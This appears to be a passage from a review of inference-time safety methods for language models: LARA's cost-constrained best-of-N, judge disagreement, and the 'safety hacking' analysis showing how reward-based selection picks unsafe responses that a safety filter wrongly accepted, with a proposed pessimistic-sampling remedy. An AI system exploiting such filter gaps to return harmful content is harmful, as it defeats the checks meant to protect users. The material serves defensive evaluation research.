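LARA chooses λ by setting a limit on average cost. The team generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts with the base model and scored them all. For any λ, these scores can be used to estimate the average cost under the tilted distribution, whose exponent is now (r − λc)/β. Here β controls how far selection may move from the base model. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. As a precaution, the team repeated the calculation on 10,000 random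 resamples of the data and used a λ near the top of the resulting values.

The table shows what happened when the team varied the limit for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

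The method met every limit that the base model's responses made possible, but the last small reduction required a very large weight on cost. With λ = 17.37, one point of cost outweighs 17 points of reward, so helpfulness hardly affects the choice.

LARA's team set the limit at −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because the Llama model already had a low average cost before any selection. The limit is therefore not an absolute standard of safety. On the scale that Dai and colleagues designed, an average of 0.8 would be on the unsafe side. But LARA's team trained its own cost models and describes training them on comparisons alone. If so, a cost of zero has no fixed meaning, and meeting the limit shows only that average cost fell to a level the team had chosen.

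### Whether the two judges agreed

The team compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO fine-tune the model. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning with a reward model and a cost model, while SafeDPO is a safety-focused variant of Direct Preference Optimization. ARGS, CD-Q (from Controlled Decoding) and PARGS guide the choice of each token. PARGS is a version of ARGS that trains its reward model on partial responses. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama model.

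The unified Beaver models scored the responses first. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the helpfulness and harmlessness of each response from 1 to 10.

| Comparison | Beaver models | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall trade-off | Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
| Best-of-20 with LARA against SafeDPO | More helpful, similarly harmless | About equal |
| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the starting model | Poor helpfulness |
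| CD-Q | Less helpful than the starting model, but the most harmless token-guided method | The strongest token-guided method |
| Changing λ in best-of-20 | Large effect | Almost no effect |

On the Beaver models' scores, best-of-20 with LARA's λ set to 0.6 had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any inference-time method. With λ = 0 its responses were highly harmful, and with λ = 2 it lost helpfulness for little extra safety.

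The poor results for token guidance may be partly due to the guidance weight, which the team set to 2 for all three methods. Wang and colleagues had found that raising the weight in ARGS to 2 made GPT-4 prefer the base model's replies, although the same weight can have a different effect with another reward model.

The team trained its own reward and cost models to guide the responses, and used the separate Beaver models to score them. But the guidance models were trained on BeaverTails, and the Beaver models were probably trained on some of the same labels. Safe RLHF and BeaverTails used the same labelling method, and the reported accuracy of Safe RLHF's first-round reward model is the same as that of the BeaverTails reward model, 78.13%. The guidance models and the Beaver models could therefore share errors, which would inflate the measured gains of every method that uses the guidance models.

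The effect of λ, LARA's main contribution, barely showed in ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a more independent judge. The team thinks this is because GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. If a response became safer but less useful, the two changes could cancel out in both ratings. The team therefore recommends the Beaver models for measuring the trade-off.

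This explanation is plausible, but a low correlation isn't evidence that the scores are accurate, because two sets of random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The BeaverTails labels define helpfulness without regard to harm, so a low correlation is likely whether or not the scores are right. And GPT-4o-mini could detect some changes in harm, since it rated the token-guided methods as more harmless when λ increased. The experiment didn't include human ratings of the best-of-20 responses, which would settle whether λ = 0.6 made them noticeably safer.

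Dai and colleagues did collect human labels for their own fine-tuned models. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that workers marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. This supports using separate scorers in general, but it is weaker evidence about LARA because Dai and colleagues gathered new attacks and labels between rounds, whereas LARA keeps its scorers fixed.

### How selection amplifies a filter's mistakes

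LARA can still return a harmful response if the response's reward is high enough. Constrained best-of-N is stricter. It draws N responses, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If the safety model rejects them all, the method returns nothing.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) analyses how this can fail. The safety model wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses, which compete with the safe ones on reward. If the reward model tends to score the unsafe ones highest, best-of-N will tend to select them. Wachi and colleagues call it "safety hacking" when the method returns an unsafe response that passed the filter.

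In the extreme case, every unsafe response that passes the filter scores higher than every safe one. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe response whenever the accepted candidates include at least one. If a share ε of accepted responses is unsafe, the probability is 1 − (1 − ε)^N for N accepted candidates. With ε = 0.5%:

| Accepted candidates | Chance of an unsafe result, highest reward | Chance of an unsafe result, random choice |
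|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.5% |

Best-of-64 would return an unsafe response more than a quarter of the time, although 99.5% of the accepted responses are safe.

The main theorem covers less extreme cases. Pick any reward threshold. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The probability of returning an unsafe response is then at least

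(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The expression is the probability that at least one unsafe response exceeds the threshold and no safe response does, in which case an unsafe response must be selected. With a = 0.1%, b = 1% and N = 100, the probability is about 57%.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting an unsafe response can approach 100% as N grows if unsafe responses increasingly outnumber safe ones at the very top of the reward scale. This can happen even if the filter accepts very few unsafe responses and both scorers have small average errors. If safe responses dominate at the top, a larger N makes the result safer.

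In a simulation that produced both outcomes, the filter accepted safe responses in 39% of draws and unsafe ones in 1%, and correctly rejected the rest. When the reward model's errors were five times as large for the accepted unsafe responses as for the accepted safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe response rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both, that chance fell to zero by N = 32.

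### The effect in a real language model

Wachi and colleagues then used 714 test prompts from collections of harmful requests and attacks. They generated 256 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labelled which of the selected responses were unsafe. The team repeated the ranking with Skywork, a different reward model, using the same responses and filter decisions.

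| Unsafe responses returned | Beaver reward | Skywork reward |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| N = 256, no safe candidate available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| N = 256, an unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows divide the N = 256 results by cause, apart from rounding. In most failures with the Beaver reward, drawing more responses had produced a safe candidate, but the method rejected it. Skywork ranked the same candidates differently, and increasing N made its selections safer.

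The Beaver reward may have done worse because of how BeaverTails was labelled. Workers ranked helpfulness without regard to harm, so a complete answer to a dangerous question should score highly. Separate labels make each scorer's task clearer, but the reward model then gives no protection when the filter fails.

The percentages depend on the HarmBench classifier, which can be wrong. The 9.1% at N = 1 is the rate at which it labelled responses unsafe after Llama Guard had accepted them, so it may include some safe responses. The comparison between the two reward models is more reliable because the same classifier labelled the responses for both. With ShieldGemma, a Google safety model, as the filter and the Beaver reward for ranking, the rate also rose, from 12.1% to 14.8% (standard errors 1.0 and 1.3 points), but the increase was smaller and less certain.

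### A remedy that limits the damage

The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the same filter but selects less aggressively. It clips the rewards to a fixed range, then uses the weighting from Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much selection can raise any response's probability.

The proof shows that the method makes no accepted response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as a random choice among the accepted responses would, where R is the width of the clipped range and β is a setting. With R = 4 and β = 1, the factor is 5. In the extreme case above, the chance of an unsafe result would be at most 2.5%, however many candidates the method drew, compared with 27% for best-of-64.

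In the simulation, the remedy with β = 1 kept the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With β = 0.02, which allows much stronger selection, the rate reached 15.2% at N = 8,192.

Constrained pessimistic sampling can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has accepted. It can also do worse than constrained best-of-N when the reward model ranks safe responses highly. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. It limited how strongly the reward model could favour any response, including the safe ones. A developer could tell whether the method is likely to help by, for instance, labelling the highest-scoring accepted responses as safe or unsafe.

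### Why a lower average can hide more severe harm

LARA limits average cost, so improvements in ordinary responses can make up for an increase in severe failures. In this invented example, selection makes most responses more cautious but triples the share that are severely harmful:

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of severely harmful responses, each with cost 10 | 1% | 3% |
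| Cost of every other response | −2 | −4 |
| Average cost | −1.88 | −3.58 |

By average cost, the system has become much safer. A person looking for dangerous instructions would be three times as likely to get them.

Selection could produce this pattern in two ways. First, at λ = 0.6, a response with a cost of 10 beats one with a cost of −4 if its reward is more than 8.4 points higher, which is possible when the reward does not account for harm. Second, the cost model may underestimate the harm in an unusual response. Best-of-N tends to pick responses with underestimated costs for the same reason it picks those with overestimated rewards.

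The cost scale is also a problem because workers recorded which response was more harmful, but not by how much. If everyone agrees that an insult and bomb-making instructions are each worse than a polite answer, the comparisons may give the insult and the instructions similar costs. An average then treats them as similar failures.

Dai and colleagues originally required every response to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this safety condition with one on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for every possible response. LARA also constrains the average cost, and the paper acknowledges that this can miss rare but severe failures.

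Researchers can make such failures visible by also reporting how many responses exceed a harm threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) plots the harm score of every test response beside a line marking the threshold, so readers can see how many cross it and by how far. Detecting rare failures still requires a large test. If 1,024 responses to different prompts contained no severe failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Drawing many responses to each prompt, as worst-of-N does, makes rare failures easier to find.

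### Direct tests of harmful help and needless refusal

A learned cost scores each response on a scale that most readers can't interpret. Direct tests check something simpler: whether the model helped with a harmful request, and whether it refused a harmless one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench cover harmful requests, while OR-Bench and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest cover requests that a model might wrongly refuse. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites SORRY-Bench, XSTest and OR-Bench.

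| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average learned cost | A general shift towards responses that the cost model rates as less harmful | Rare severe failures, and any harm that the cost model doesn't recognise |
| Rate of harmful compliance | How often the model gives harmful help when asked for it | Needless refusals, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect result |
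| Rate of needless refusal | How often the model turns away a harmless request | Harmful help, since a model that answers everything gets a perfect result |

In the email example, A would fail a test of harmful compliance, while B and C would both pass. The test would detect the improvement from λ = 0 to λ = 0.6 but not the loss of useful help at λ = 2. A test of needless refusal would detect that loss if λ = 2 also made the system refuse people who had forgotten their own passwords.

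Direct tests need judges too. The phrase search used on XSTest in the audit of Anthropic's data couldn't distinguish a refusal from a confused apology, and the HarmBench classifier is a language model. But a yes-or-no question is probably easier to judge reliably. The BeaverTails workers agreed more often on safety labels than on harmlessness comparisons, and the unified Beaver cost model was more accurate at classifying responses than at ranking them. People can also check yes-or-no results more easily, by reading the responses marked harmful and deciding whether they are.

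The yes-or-no format loses information about severity. A reply explaining how to shoplift and one explaining how to make a poison would each count as one failure, unless the researchers report results by type of request.

Both 2026 studies drew their test prompts from collections designed to provoke harm, so neither measured how often its method refused ordinary requests. The LARA team could measure this by running the same base model and scorers on the safe prompts in XSTest at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2 and counting the refusals.
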